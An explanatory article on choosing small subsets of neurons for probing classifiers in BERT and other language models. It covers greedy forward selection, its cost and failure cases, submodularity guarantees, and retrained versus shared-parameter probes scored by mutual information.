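# Selecting neuron subsets for probes: greedy search, retraining and cheaper approximations

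## Probes, neurons and the problem of choosing a subset

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from those numbers alone. If it predicts well, the numbers carry information about the property. In neuron subset selection, researchers look for the few numbers that the probe needs.

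BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a sentence. A representation is the vector that a network produces for a word, token or text at a given layer. Each of BERT's 768 coordinates is a neuron, and its value for a particular word is the neuron's activation. The representation depends on context, so "read" has one vector in the present-tense sentence "I read every day" and a different one in the past-tense sentence "I read it yesterday".

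A tense probe takes such a vector and returns a probability that the verb is in the past tense. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To train it, a researcher leaves BERT unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities fit a collection of words with known tenses.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses three sets of labelled words. The researchers trained the probe on the training set, chose neurons using the validation set, and measured how well those neurons did on the test set. For English tense, the sets had 17,488, 2,059 and 1,921 words respectively, split fairly evenly between present and past. The validation and test sets are both "held-out" data, because the probe's weights are not fitted to them.

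The test words also have to be kept out of neuron selection. Suppose all 768 neurons were useless and a probe on each one guessed at random. On 2,059 validation words, the best of 768 independent probes would still get about 53 or 54 percent right by chance. If a researcher picked that neuron and reported its validation score, the result would be spurious, and the probe's accuracy on fresh test words would be about 50 percent.

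### Why anyone restricts a probe

Most early probing work tested whether a property is present in a representation, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call extrinsic probing. Intrinsic probing also examines how the representation encodes the property, and in particular which neurons carry it. A probe on all 768 neurons can show whether the property is present without showing which neurons carry it, since a good score could come from two neurons that hold nearly all the information or from several hundred that each contribute a little.

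Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two neurons of multilingual BERT largely separate English present from past. Across 36 languages and a range of grammatical properties, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured a reasonable amount of information on average, and adding more helped little. FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers, needed roughly 10. The researchers call fastText's encoding more "focal" and BERT's more "dispersed", by analogy with neuroscience.

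A small subset of neurons is also easier for a person to inspect than all 768, since the activations of two neurons fit on a single scatter plot. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) cites earlier studies in which researchers used knowledge of particular neurons to control the text a model generates and to reduce potential biases. A good probe isn't enough for such edits, though, because it finds neurons whose activations correlate with tense, and the network may not use some of those neurons.

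Probing a subset of neurons also makes the probe and its data smaller, although BERT still has to run in full. A linear probe for two tenses has 769 parameters on the full vector and 51 on 50 neurons. The activations of a million words, at four bytes each, take up about 3 gigabytes for all 768 neurons and 200 megabytes for 50. A smaller probe is also less able to memorise accidental patterns in its training words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) claim this advantage for their probes, which use at most k neurons.

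Gurnee and colleagues add a caution about the word "neuron". They probe the activations inside a transformer's MLP layers, where each unit passes through its own nonlinear function. This makes the individual coordinates special, so there is some reason to expect a property to line up with one of them. The residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, has no such step. One could rotate its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the network's behaviour, so there is no general reason for tense to sit in a few coordinates rather than in a direction that mixes hundreds. BERT's 768-number output is a sum of this kind, after some rescaling, so nothing in the architecture guaranteed that 35 neurons would be enough.

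### The objective

Let *D* be the set of all *d* neurons (here *d* = 768) and let *k* be the number to select. A candidate subset *C* is a set of neurons that a search considers feeding to the probe, and *h*<sub>C</sub> is what remains of a representation after dropping every activation outside *C*. Given *N* held-out words, each with a correct label π, the task is to find

$$C^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{C \subseteq D,\; |C| = k} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\!\left(\pi^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

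The log-likelihood of the labels is the sum, over all held-out words, of the log probability that the probe assigned to the correct tense. The best subset has the highest log-likelihood.

With one candidate subset, the probe gives probability 0.9 to "past" for the held-out word "walked" and 0.6 to "present" for "sings". The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.105 and −0.511, add up to a score of −0.616. With another candidate subset, the probabilities of the correct answers are 0.99 and 0.02, and the score is −0.010 − 3.912 = −3.922. A perfect probe would score 0, and one that always gave each tense a probability of 0.5 would score −1.386. The second subset therefore scores much worse than the first, and worse than a coin flip, even though its probe classifies one of the two words correctly with high confidence. Its accuracy, which only counts correct answers, is 50%, the same as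 expected from a coin flip.

The subscript *C* on θ indicates that the probe's parameters depend on the chosen subset of neurons, and this dependence accounts for most of the computation. Weights that suit neurons 5 and 80 together are generally wrong for neurons 5 and 311, so most kinds of probe must be retrained to score each new subset accurately.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues cap the size of the subset, while Stańczak and colleagues fix it at exactly *k*. This difference can matter because real probes learn from a finite number of words, so an extra neuron can lower their held-out score. An ideal probe could ignore a useless neuron.

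### How large the search is, and how hard

Scoring neurons one at a time is not enough to find the best subset. Two neurons may each predict tense well but carry the same information, so using both is hardly better than using one. Another neuron may look useless alone but become informative when the probe can compare it with a different one. A search therefore has to score whole subsets, and the number of possible subsets is enormous.

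The 768 neurons of BERT have 2<sup>768</sup> subsets, or about 10<sup>231</sup>, which Stańczak and colleagues note is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Even with the size fixed at 50 neurons, there are about 10<sup>79</sup> subsets. Exhaustive search is feasible only for very small subsets. At one second per probe, a single machine would take three and a half days to test all 294,528 pairs, about two years and five months to test the 75 million triples, and around 450 years to test all sets of four.

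A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, since many problems with astronomically many possible answers have fast algorithms. But there is good reason to think that no fast algorithm for subset selection works in every case. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input would also give fast solutions to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Maier (2026) reported in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026.

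The usual citation for this hardness is a little indirect. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rely on *Computing optimal subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007), which studies how to pick a preferred set of items when the preferences depend on the items' attributes, and involves no classifier. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2015) is much closer to linear probing. Its theorem covers logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, with a fixed penalty for every nonzero weight. Even getting within a certain distance of the best total is NP-hard, and that distance grows with the number of examples and variables. The probing objective fixes *k* instead of penalizing each neuron, but it is still hard, because anyone with a fast method for fixed *k* could solve the penalized problem by running it for every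 *k* from 1 to *d*, adding the penalties and keeping the best result.

The problem remains hard even with looser requirements. In *Variable Selection is Hard*, Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) studied linear regression in which some *k* variables are known to reproduce the target exactly. They showed that, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can in general fit the target even roughly, even if it may use many more than *k* variables.

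All of these theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that tense in BERT is a hard instance. They also concern fit to the training data, whereas the probing objective is a trained probe's score on held-out words. A solver may well find the best five neurons for a particular dataset and prove that they are the best. But researchers cannot expect a method that is fast and exact for every dataset and every *k*. In practice, they have to keep *k* small or accept a subset that is probably good without proof that it is the best.

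An approximation algorithm with a guarantee is an intermediate option, but the known guarantees do not always apply to the problem at hand. *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* (Yi and Li, 2026) studies linear regression with a penalty on squared weights and proves that choosing the best *k* variables is NP-hard even when the data matrix has rank 2, meaning that every variable is a combination of the same two underlying ones. One of the paper's algorithms comes within a factor of *k*/(*k* − *r* + 1) of the optimum, where *r* is the rank, provided that *k* is at least *r*. This suits medical data with thousands of variables and a few dozen patients. The tense data has many more examples than variables, with 17,488 training words for 768 neurons, so its rank is probably close to 768, far above the *k* of 50 used to select neurons.

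A fast search may also need more data than an exhaustive one. Gao and Aragam (2025), in *Optimality and computational barriers in variable selection under dependence*, studied how many examples a method needs to recover the relevant variables in a linear model with Gaussian noise. Checking every subset needs essentially the fewest examples possible. Under standard complexity assumptions, computationally efficient methods need more in the worst case, and the gap arises when the variables depend strongly on one another. Neurons in the same layer often do, so a fast search may miss neurons that an exhaustive search would find from the same words.

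### Searching and scoring

Every selection method involves separate choices about how to search the candidate subsets and how to score the ones it visits. The objective above uses held-out log-likelihood, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that any function that scores a subset would fit their framework, including accuracy and mutual information (the amount that the activations reveal about the label). *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), a later study of multilingual models, specifies only "some informativeness measure" in its definition. The size of a linear probe's weights can also serve as a score. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that it would be less robust than measured performance, because weights shift when neurons overlap in what they encode, when activations vary on different scales, and when the researcher changes the penalty used in training.

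Separating the two decisions helps diagnose a bad result. If a method returns a poor subset, it may never have tried a better one, or it may have tried one and scored it too low. The second failure is easy to overlook because the score comes from a probe, which can perform poorly even on neurons that hold plenty of information.

The most direct way to score a subset is to train a new probe on it, and researchers usually combine this with a greedy search, which adds one neuron at a time. Even with greedy search, a single property takes tens of thousands of training runs, which faster methods avoid in different ways. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations for each label once, then derive a probe for any subset from it. Stańczak and colleagues train a single classifier on randomly drawn subsets, so the same weights can be used for any subset. In 2019,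 Dalvi and colleagues trained one linear probe on all the neurons, with a penalty that shrinks its weights, and ranked the neurons by the resulting weights. An even simpler method scores each neuron separately, for instance by the difference between its average activation on past-tense and present-tense verbs, and takes the top *k*. Gurnee and colleagues instead used exact solvers for small *k*, after discarding the less promising neurons. These solvers can prove that no other subset of the remaining neurons gives a better fit.

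## Greedy forward selection: the algorithm, its cost and its failures

Greedy forward selection builds a subset one neuron at a time. At each step it tries every remaining neuron alongside those already in the set, adds the one that gives the best score, and never removes it. Statisticians have long chosen regression variables this way, under names such as forward regression and forward stepwise selection. Das and Kempe note in *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) that all commercial statistics packages include greedy methods of this kind.

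To select *k* neurons for a tense probe, a researcher would:

1. Start with an empty set *S*.
2. For every neuron *j* outside *S*, train a probe on the training words that uses only *j* and the neurons in *S*.
3. Compute the log-likelihood that each of these probes gives to the validation labels.
4. Add to *S* the neuron whose probe scored highest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until *S* contains *k* neurons, then evaluate the final probe on the test words.

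The search could also stop as soon as no neuron improves the validation score. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead continued to 50 neurons even when the log-likelihood fell. Log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so adding a neuron with some outlying activations may raise accuracy but lower the log-likelihood.

Greedy forward selection ranks neurons by the order in which it adds them. The first 10 are the ones a search with *k* = 10 would have returned, so a single run to 50 neurons gives a subset of every size up to 50.

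### Counting the subsets

The first step scores *d* subsets, one for each neuron. The second scores *d* − 1, because one neuron is already in the set, and the last scores *d* − *k* + 1. The total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(d-i) \;=\; kd - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, this is 38,400 − 1,225 = 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead give 38,400, which is *kd* without the correction for the shrinking pool of candidates. Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the sum for 51 steps.

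A much larger discrepancy appears in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which states that ranking all the neurons greedily with a linear probe would require retraining the probe *d*! times. For BERT, where *d* = 768, that is about 10<sup>1884</sup>. But *d*! is the number of possible rankings, and greedy selection doesn't compare whole rankings. It scores 768 subsets to choose the first neuron, 767 to choose the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of *d*(*d* + 1)/2 = 295,296. This is barely more than the number of neuron pairs, so a full greedy ranking with retraining takes a lot of compute but is possible.

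| Neurons available | *d* | *k* | Subsets scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT layer | 768 | 50 | 37,175 |
| One BERT layer, full ranking | 768 | 768 | 295,296 |
| All 12 BERT layers | 9,216 | 50 | 459,575 |
| One MLP layer of Pythia 6.9B | 16,384 | 50 | 817,975 |

Searches over several layers at once are common. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), for example, searched all 9,216 neurons in BERT's 12 layers for those that distinguish machine-written from human text. It avoided a greedy search by training one probe with a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero.

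The number of subsets that greedy selection tests grows in proportion to *d* and almost in proportion to *k*, whereas the number of possible subsets grows much faster. Greedy selection saves time by skipping nearly all of them. It tests every set of one neuron, but only 767 of the 294,528 pairs and 766 of the 75 million triples. Antverg and Belinkov give this as one reason why greedy rankings may get worse as the subset grows.

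### A pair that greedy selection misses

Let the label *s* be +1 for past tense and −1 for present, with both equally common, and suppose that a network has only three neurons:

- A = *s* + *n*, where the noise *n* has variance 4
- B = *n* + *e*, where *e* is tiny noise with variance 0.04
- C = *s* + *m*, where the noise *m* has variance 1

All three noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, and are independent of one another and of the label. The term *n* could represent anything unrelated to tense that affects both A and B, such as how common the word is.

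A probe on C alone predicts "past" whenever the activation is above zero. The average past-tense activation is 1, which is one standard deviation above this threshold, so the probe is right 84% of the time. The noise in A has a standard deviation of 2, so the average is half a standard deviation above the threshold and accuracy is 69%. B carries no information about the label, so a probe on it does no better than chance. Greedy selection therefore starts with C.

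In the second step, the search compares A and B as partners for C. When neurons have independent noise, the squares of their distances from the threshold, measured in standard deviations, add up. For C and A, the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the combined distance is √1.25 ≈ 1.12 and the accuracy is 87%. B is unrelated to both the label and the noise in C, so adding it leaves accuracy at 84%. The search adds A and returns C and A.

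But subtracting B from A gives *s* − *e*, the label with almost no noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so each class is centred five standard deviations from the threshold. With slightly better weights, a probe on A and B makes about one mistake in four million words.

| Neurons | Accuracy of the best probe | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 0.20 |
| B | 50% | 0 |
| C | 84% | 0.50 |
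| A and C | 87% | 0.56 |
| B and C | 84% | 0.50 |
| A and B | over 99.9999% | 0.96 |
| A, B and C | over 99.9999% | 0.96 |

*R*² is the share of the label's variance that the best linear prediction explains. Choosing neurons by *R*², accuracy or log-likelihood would lead to the same mistake here. More training data would not help, because the figures are for ideal probes.

B is useful only alongside A, because it lets the probe cancel A's noise. Greedy selection scores each neuron together with the current set, so B doesn't improve the score until A has been added. In this example, a third step would add B and recover most of the lost accuracy, but the set would still include C unnecessarily. With hundreds of neurons, greedy selection may never add B. If the variance of *n* were 100, A alone would be right only 54% of the time, and any neuron with independent noise and a slightly stronger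 signal would enter the set first. Fifty such neurons could fill the subset before A was added.

The loss from greedy selection can be arbitrarily large. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a linear regression with three variables, two of which together reproduce the target exactly. One of these two is uncorrelated with the target, and the other has a correlation of only *z*. The third variable has a correlation of 2*z*, so greedy selection picks it first and ends up with the wrong pair. For *z* = 0.1, that pair has an *R*² of 0.049 instead of 1, and its *R*² goes to zero as *z* shrinks.

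In the A, B and C example, the best single neuron is C but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can put the best neuron first and the best pair in the top two places. A researcher who needs the best subset of each size may have to search each size separately.

### Redundant neurons

Neurons can also carry overlapping information about the label. Suppose the network has a fourth neuron that copies C almost exactly. A probe on the copy alone would be 84% accurate, the same as a probe on C, and a probe on both would still be only 84% accurate. A method that scores neurons separately would pick C and its copy as the top two. Greedy selection would add C and then A, because adding the copy would not improve the probe. The encyclopedia entry *Feature Selection* (2016) calls such a copy a redundant feature.

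Greedy selection avoids adding neurons that duplicate those already chosen, so a neuron left out of the subset may still carry information about tense. If two neurons are nearly identical, the choice between them may depend on which words happen to be in the validation set. Each later choice depends on the earlier ones, so choosing the other neuron may also change the rest of the subset.

Redundancy may help explain a result from multilingual BERT. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons for the same grammatical property in different languages. Two random selections of 100 neurons from 768 would share about 13. The greedy rankings, which came from the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, rarely showed consistent overlap across languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this may be a weakness of the method. The Gaussian probe's assumptions could also be responsible.

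Recent models seem to be very redundant. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes probes that detect factual hallucinations from neurons in a language model's feed-forward (MLP) layers, and compares selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons did better than the random average for every model and subset size. In another comparison, their advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and, more weakly, up to 128 for Llama. A few hundred random neurons can recover much of the signal, so the selected neurons are better understood as an efficient way to read the information than as the only neurons that carry it.

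### When greedy selection is provably close to optimal

Redundancy makes a neuron less valuable as the set grows, while the partnership of A and B makes a neuron more valuable. Greedy selection has a strong guarantee if only the first effect occurs. Let *f*(*S*) be the score of a set *S*, measured as the improvement over a probe with no neurons. The function *f* is submodular if, whenever *S* is contained in *T* and neuron *j* is in neither,

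$$f(S\cup\{j\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T\cup\{j\}) - f(T)$$

In words, a neuron adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. The three-neuron example breaks this rule, since B adds nothing to *R*² on its own but adds 0.76 once A is in the set.

Suppose that *f* is submodular and never falls when the set grows. At any point in the search, adding all *k* neurons of the best subset at once would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding those neurons separately must sum to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/*k* of it. Greedy selection adds the neuron with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps,

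$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right] f(S_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right) f(S_{\text{best}})$$

The guaranteed share is 75% for two neurons and 63.6% for 50, and it approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, as *k* grows. If the best 50 neurons carried 0.9 bits of information about tense, greedy selection would find 50 that carry at least 0.57 bits. This is the worst case, and greedy selection often does much better.

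Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, examined whether more computation could improve greedy selection's guarantee. They analysed algorithms that try every starting set of *q* elements and complete each one greedily. Ordinary greedy selection is the case *q* = 0. When selecting 50 of 768 neurons, trying every neuron as a starting point (*q* = 1) would mean scoring about 28 million subsets instead of 37,175, and would raise the guarantee only from 63.6% to 64.3% of the optimum. They also proved that no other algorithm with a comparable number of computations can offer a better guarantee for submodular functions in general.

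Whether this theory applies to probing depends on the score and on how the neurons are related. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, showed that the information a set of features gives about a label is submodular if the features are conditionally independent given the label. When the label is verb tense, neurons meet this condition if one neuron's activation doesn't help predict another's among past-tense verbs alone, or among present-tense verbs alone.

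The proof uses entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty. Let *Y* be the label, *S* the activations of the neurons in the current set and *X* the activation of a new neuron. Under conditional independence, the information that *X* adds is

$$H(X \mid S) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the new neuron given those already in the set, and it can only shrink as the set grows. The second term is the uncertainty about the new neuron once the label is known. It doesn't depend on the set, because given the label, the other neurons provide no further information about the new one. The difference therefore shrinks or stays the same, as submodularity requires. The 1 − 1/*e* guarantee then holds, and Krause and Guestrin proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant fraction unless P = NP.

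Unconditional independence is not enough. Krause and Guestrin give the example of two fair coin flips and a label that is 1 when they differ. The flips are independent and neither alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. Once the label is known, either flip determines the other, so they are not conditionally independent. (A linear probe would fail even with both flips, because no weighted sum of them separates the labels.) A and B also fail the condition, because they share the noise *n* within each tense.

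Accuracy need not be submodular even when the condition holds. Suppose that three neurons each switch on or off and match the tense 70% of the time, with independent errors. A probe on one neuron is right 70% of the time, and a probe on two is no better because it can only guess when they disagree. A majority vote of all three is right 78.4% of the time. The third neuron would therefore add nothing to a set of one but adds 8.4 percentage points to a set of two. A greedy search that used accuracy could stop too early, after one neuron, because adding either of the others would bring no immediate gain. Log-likelihood already improves at the second step, since two neurons that agree justify more confidence.

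Researchers in pattern recognition noticed such problems early. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, showed by counterexample that the best subset need not contain the best single feature, even when the features are conditionally independent. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, studied the same problem for pairs of measurements, judged by their probability of error.

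### Correlated neurons and the submodularity ratio

Conditional independence is hard to believe for neurons in the same layer. They all depend on the same input, so their activations probably vary together within each tense, for instance with the word's frequency or its place in the sentence. Das and Kempe therefore measure how far a score departs from submodularity. Their submodularity ratio compares the gains from adding neurons separately with the gain from adding them together:

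$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S}\; \frac{\sum_{j\in S}\left[f(L\cup\{j\})-f(L)\right]}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}$$

Here *L* ranges over all subsets of the neurons that greedy selection returned, and *S* over all groups of up to *k* neurons outside *L*. If *f* is submodular, the ratio is at least 1. A ratio near 0 means that adding some group all at once raises *f* far more than the sum of the gains from adding each of its neurons alone. For linear regression scored by *R*², Das and Kempe proved that greedy selection reaches at least a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−γ</sup> of the best possible score. The proof is the same as before, except that each step is only guaranteed to close γ/*k* of the gap.

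In the three-neuron example with *k* = 2, the worst case occurs when *L* contains C and the group is A and B. On its own, A adds 0.056 to *R*² and B adds nothing. Together they add 0.463, so γ is 0.12 and greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 11% of the optimal *R*². It reaches 58%, with an *R*² of 0.56 against an optimum of 0.96.

Finding γ exactly requires searching many groups of neurons, but Das and Kempe showed that it is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any 2*k* variables. This eigenvalue is near zero when some weighted combination of the neurons barely varies, as happens when two of them are almost copies of each other. For A, B and C, this lower bound is 0.055, less than half the true ratio.

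The bound is pessimistic because strong correlation harms greedy selection only in some cases. C and its near-copy are almost perfectly correlated, so the eigenvalue is close to zero, but the small difference between them is noise and can be ignored without loss. A and B are less correlated, at 0.89, but the difference between them is almost exactly the label. Greedy search can fail when the label depends on differences between neurons that otherwise move together, and a table of correlations between neurons cannot show this by itself.

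Das and Kempe found that greedy selection was optimal or nearly optimal on data about housing prices and life expectancy, although many of the variables were strongly correlated. The submodularity ratio was below 0.4 in most cases, a level that guarantees only about a third of the best score. These problems had at most 29 variables, so the results are weak evidence about layers with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

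Elenberg and colleagues extended the guarantee from linear regression to other scores, including the log-likelihood of a logistic regression probe. They showed that γ is at least *m*/*M*, where *m* and *M* are the smallest and largest curvature of the log-likelihood as a few of the weights change. Highly correlated neurons make *m* small, because shifting weight from one to another barely changes the probe's predictions. A penalty on squared weights keeps *m* above zero, although the guarantee then applies to the penalized score.

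They also showed that selecting extra neurons can compensate for a low ratio γ. If greedy selection continues to *r* neurons, its score is at least 1 − *e*<sup>−γ*r*/*k*</sup> times the best score possible with *k* neurons. With γ = 0.4 and *k* = 50, the guarantee is 33% of that best score for 50 selected neurons and 55% for 100. The 55% figure is optimistic because γ can fall as the set grows.

These guarantees don't directly apply to the validation score in step 3 of the algorithm, because the proofs assume that an extra neuron never makes the score worse. An extra neuron never reduces the available information in principle, or a probe's fit to its own training data, but overfitting can lower the probe's score on held-out words. Elenberg and colleagues saw this overfitting in a simulation with 600 training examples and 200 features, 50 of which determined the label. The greedy methods began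 to fit noise after 50 steps.

### Variants of the search

Several changes to the search would find A and B, though they usually require more computation. Backward elimination starts with all the neurons and repeatedly removes the one whose removal hurts the probe's performance least. From A, B and C, it would remove C and keep the right pair, because it evaluates each neuron alongside all the others that remain. Going from 768 neurons down to 50 means evaluating 294,021 subsets, about eight times as many as forward selection, and most of the probes have hundreds of inputs. With few training words, such large probes overfit, which may also make the early removals unreliable.

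Swapping starts from a finished subset and tests whether replacing one of its neurons with an unselected one improves the score. In the example, replacing C with B gives the right pair. A full pass over 50 selected and 718 unselected neurons scores 35,900 subsets, which roughly doubles the computation for the search, and the researcher may need several passes. Swaps can still miss a useful pair if neither member is in the subset. A related method, forward-backward selection, checks after each addition whether it can drop an earlier neuron without lowering the score much. Elenberg and colleagues tested a version that drops a neuron if doing so lowers the score by less than half of the latest gain. On their simulated data, it performed about as well as ordinary forward selection.

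Beam search keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. With a beam of two, it would keep both C and A after the first step, then add B to A. Selecting 50 of BERT's neurons with a beam of ten requires scoring up to about 365,000 subsets. Beam search helps only if at least one member of the pair scores well enough early on to stay in the beam.

Orthogonal matching pursuit reduces the search to one training run per step, or 50 runs for 50 neurons. At each step, it trains a probe on the current set, computes the error on each training word (the true label minus the predicted probability), and adds the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with these errors. Elenberg and colleagues proved a somewhat weaker guarantee for it, 1 − *e*<sup>−*m*/*M*</sup>, and on their simulated data it did only slightly worse than forward selection. On a collection of news texts with 47,236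 features, they could run orthogonal matching pursuit but left out forward selection because it would have taken too long. Orthogonal matching pursuit still makes the same mistake on the three neurons, because B is uncorrelated with the errors of a probe on C.

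## Retraining a probe for every candidate: the benchmark and its price

Greedy forward selection depends on the quality of the scores it compares. Stańczak and colleagues call a probe retrained for each subset the "upper bound" and use it as the benchmark for probes that need less compute. The name is confusing because a retrained probe's score is a lower bound on the information that the neurons carry. It is an upper bound only in the sense that researchers expect probes of the same kind to score lower when they use less compute.

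### From cross-entropy to information

Let *H*(*Y*) be the entropy of the label, and let the conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *h*<sub>C</sub>) be the uncertainty that remains once the activations of subset *C* are known. Their difference is the mutual information:

$$I(Y; h_C) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h_C)$$

A researcher can estimate *H*(*Y*) by counting labels. The conditional entropy is harder, because it depends on the true probability *p* of each label given the activations, which nobody knows. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use a probe's probabilities *q* instead. The average of −log<sub>2</sub> *q* for the correct labels is the probe's cross-entropy. It is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over words and measured in bits. It splits into two parts:

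$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(y \mid h_C)\right] \;=\; H(Y \mid h_C) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid h_C)}{q(y \mid h_C)}\right]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match exactly and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy therefore never understates the remaining uncertainty, and

$$I(Y; h_C) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

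Two probes on the same neurons give two lower bounds on the same quantity, so the higher bound is closer to the true value. Researchers therefore call the best probe's estimate the "tightest."

The bound needs held-out words because its derivation treats the probe as fixed before the test words are drawn. In the data of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, Lithuanian gender has only 1,301 training words. A linear probe on all the neurons has enough parameters to separate that many words perfectly under almost any assignment of two labels, including a random one. Training could drive its cross-entropy on those words to zero, which would suggest that the neurons carry complete information about labels unrelated to the text. Even on held-out words, the bound is an estimate, and with a small test set it can exceed the true value by chance.

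Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides the bound by the entropy of the label:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}}{H(Y)}$$

The test set for English number has 7,266 singular words and 1,364 plural ones, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.21 bits would have an NMI of 0.67, so it would remove at least two thirds of the uncertainty. Dividing by the entropy makes it easier to compare this result with one for grammatical case in Finnish, which has many more values and higher entropy.

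NMI can also be negative. Suppose a probe ignores the activations and gives every word an 84.2% chance of being singular, the true share. Its accuracy is 84.2%, because it always guesses "singular", and its NMI is 0. Another probe also ignores the activations but gives "singular" a probability of 99%. Its accuracy is also 84.2%, but its cross-entropy is 1.06 bits and its NMI is −0.69. Compared with the first probe, its cross-entropy is 0.23 bits lower on every singular word but about 4 bits higher on every plural one.

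Accuracy can also make a useless probe look good. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy across grammatical properties in Latin, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the NMI was roughly zero.

Adding a neuron can lower a probe's held-out score, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues assign each set of neurons the highest estimate from any of its subsets. This is valid because a set contains all the information in its subsets.

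### Why each subset needs its own weights

Without retraining, a probe can give a neuron the wrong weight for the subset being tested. In the earlier example, neuron B cancels the noise in neuron A. The best probe on A alone multiplies it by only 0.5 to get the log-odds of past tense, because most of A's variation is noise. The best probe on both neurons uses 50.5 × A − 50 × B, so A's weight is about a hundred times larger when B is included.

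A shared-parameter probe has only one weight for A. Training a linear probe to minimise average cross-entropy over the two subsets would give a weight of about 1.1, which is too large for A alone and too small for the pair.

| Weights | NMI on A alone | NMI on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each subset separately | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Fitted to the pair, then used for both | −28 | 1.00 |
| One compromise, fitted to both | 0.03 | 0.59 |

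Accuracy is the same in all three rows because rescaling the weights changes the probe's confidence but not its predicted labels. With hundreds of neurons, the relative sizes of a shared probe's weights are also a compromise between subsets, which does change the predicted labels.

On training data, retraining can never lose under certain conditions. A shared linear probe handles a subset by setting the missing neurons to zero. What remains is an ordinary linear probe on that subset, with a particular set of weights and a particular intercept. Retraining searches over all possible weights and intercepts, including those, so

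$$\min_{\theta_C} L(\theta_C, C) \;\le\; L(\theta_{\text{shared}}, C) \quad \text{for every subset } C$$

where *L* is the cross-entropy on the training words. The inequality requires that both probes belong to the same family, that retraining runs until it reaches the minimum, and that it uses no penalty on the weights. A penalised probe gives up some fit for smaller weights, so its cross-entropy could be higher than the shared probe's.

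On held-out words, a shared probe can outperform a retrained one. A probe retrained on 500 neurons with few training words will overfit those words. A shared probe has to work for many different subsets, so it can't rely as heavily on any one combination of neurons, which may reduce overfitting. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether retraining works better in practice.

### The test on multilingual BERT

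Stańczak and colleagues compared the two approaches on six properties, each in a different language: number in English, gender in Portuguese, tense in Polish, voice in Russian, case in Arabic and tense in Finnish. They drew 100 random subsets of each size from the 768 neurons of multilingual BERT and scored every subset with a retrained linear probe and with shared-parameter probes. The conditional Poisson probe, a linear probe trained on randomly drawn subsets, was the best shared probe at most sizes. The table gives averages over properties and subsets.

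| Neurons | NMI, retrained | NMI, conditional Poisson | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, conditional Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 58% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 75% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 80% | 72% |
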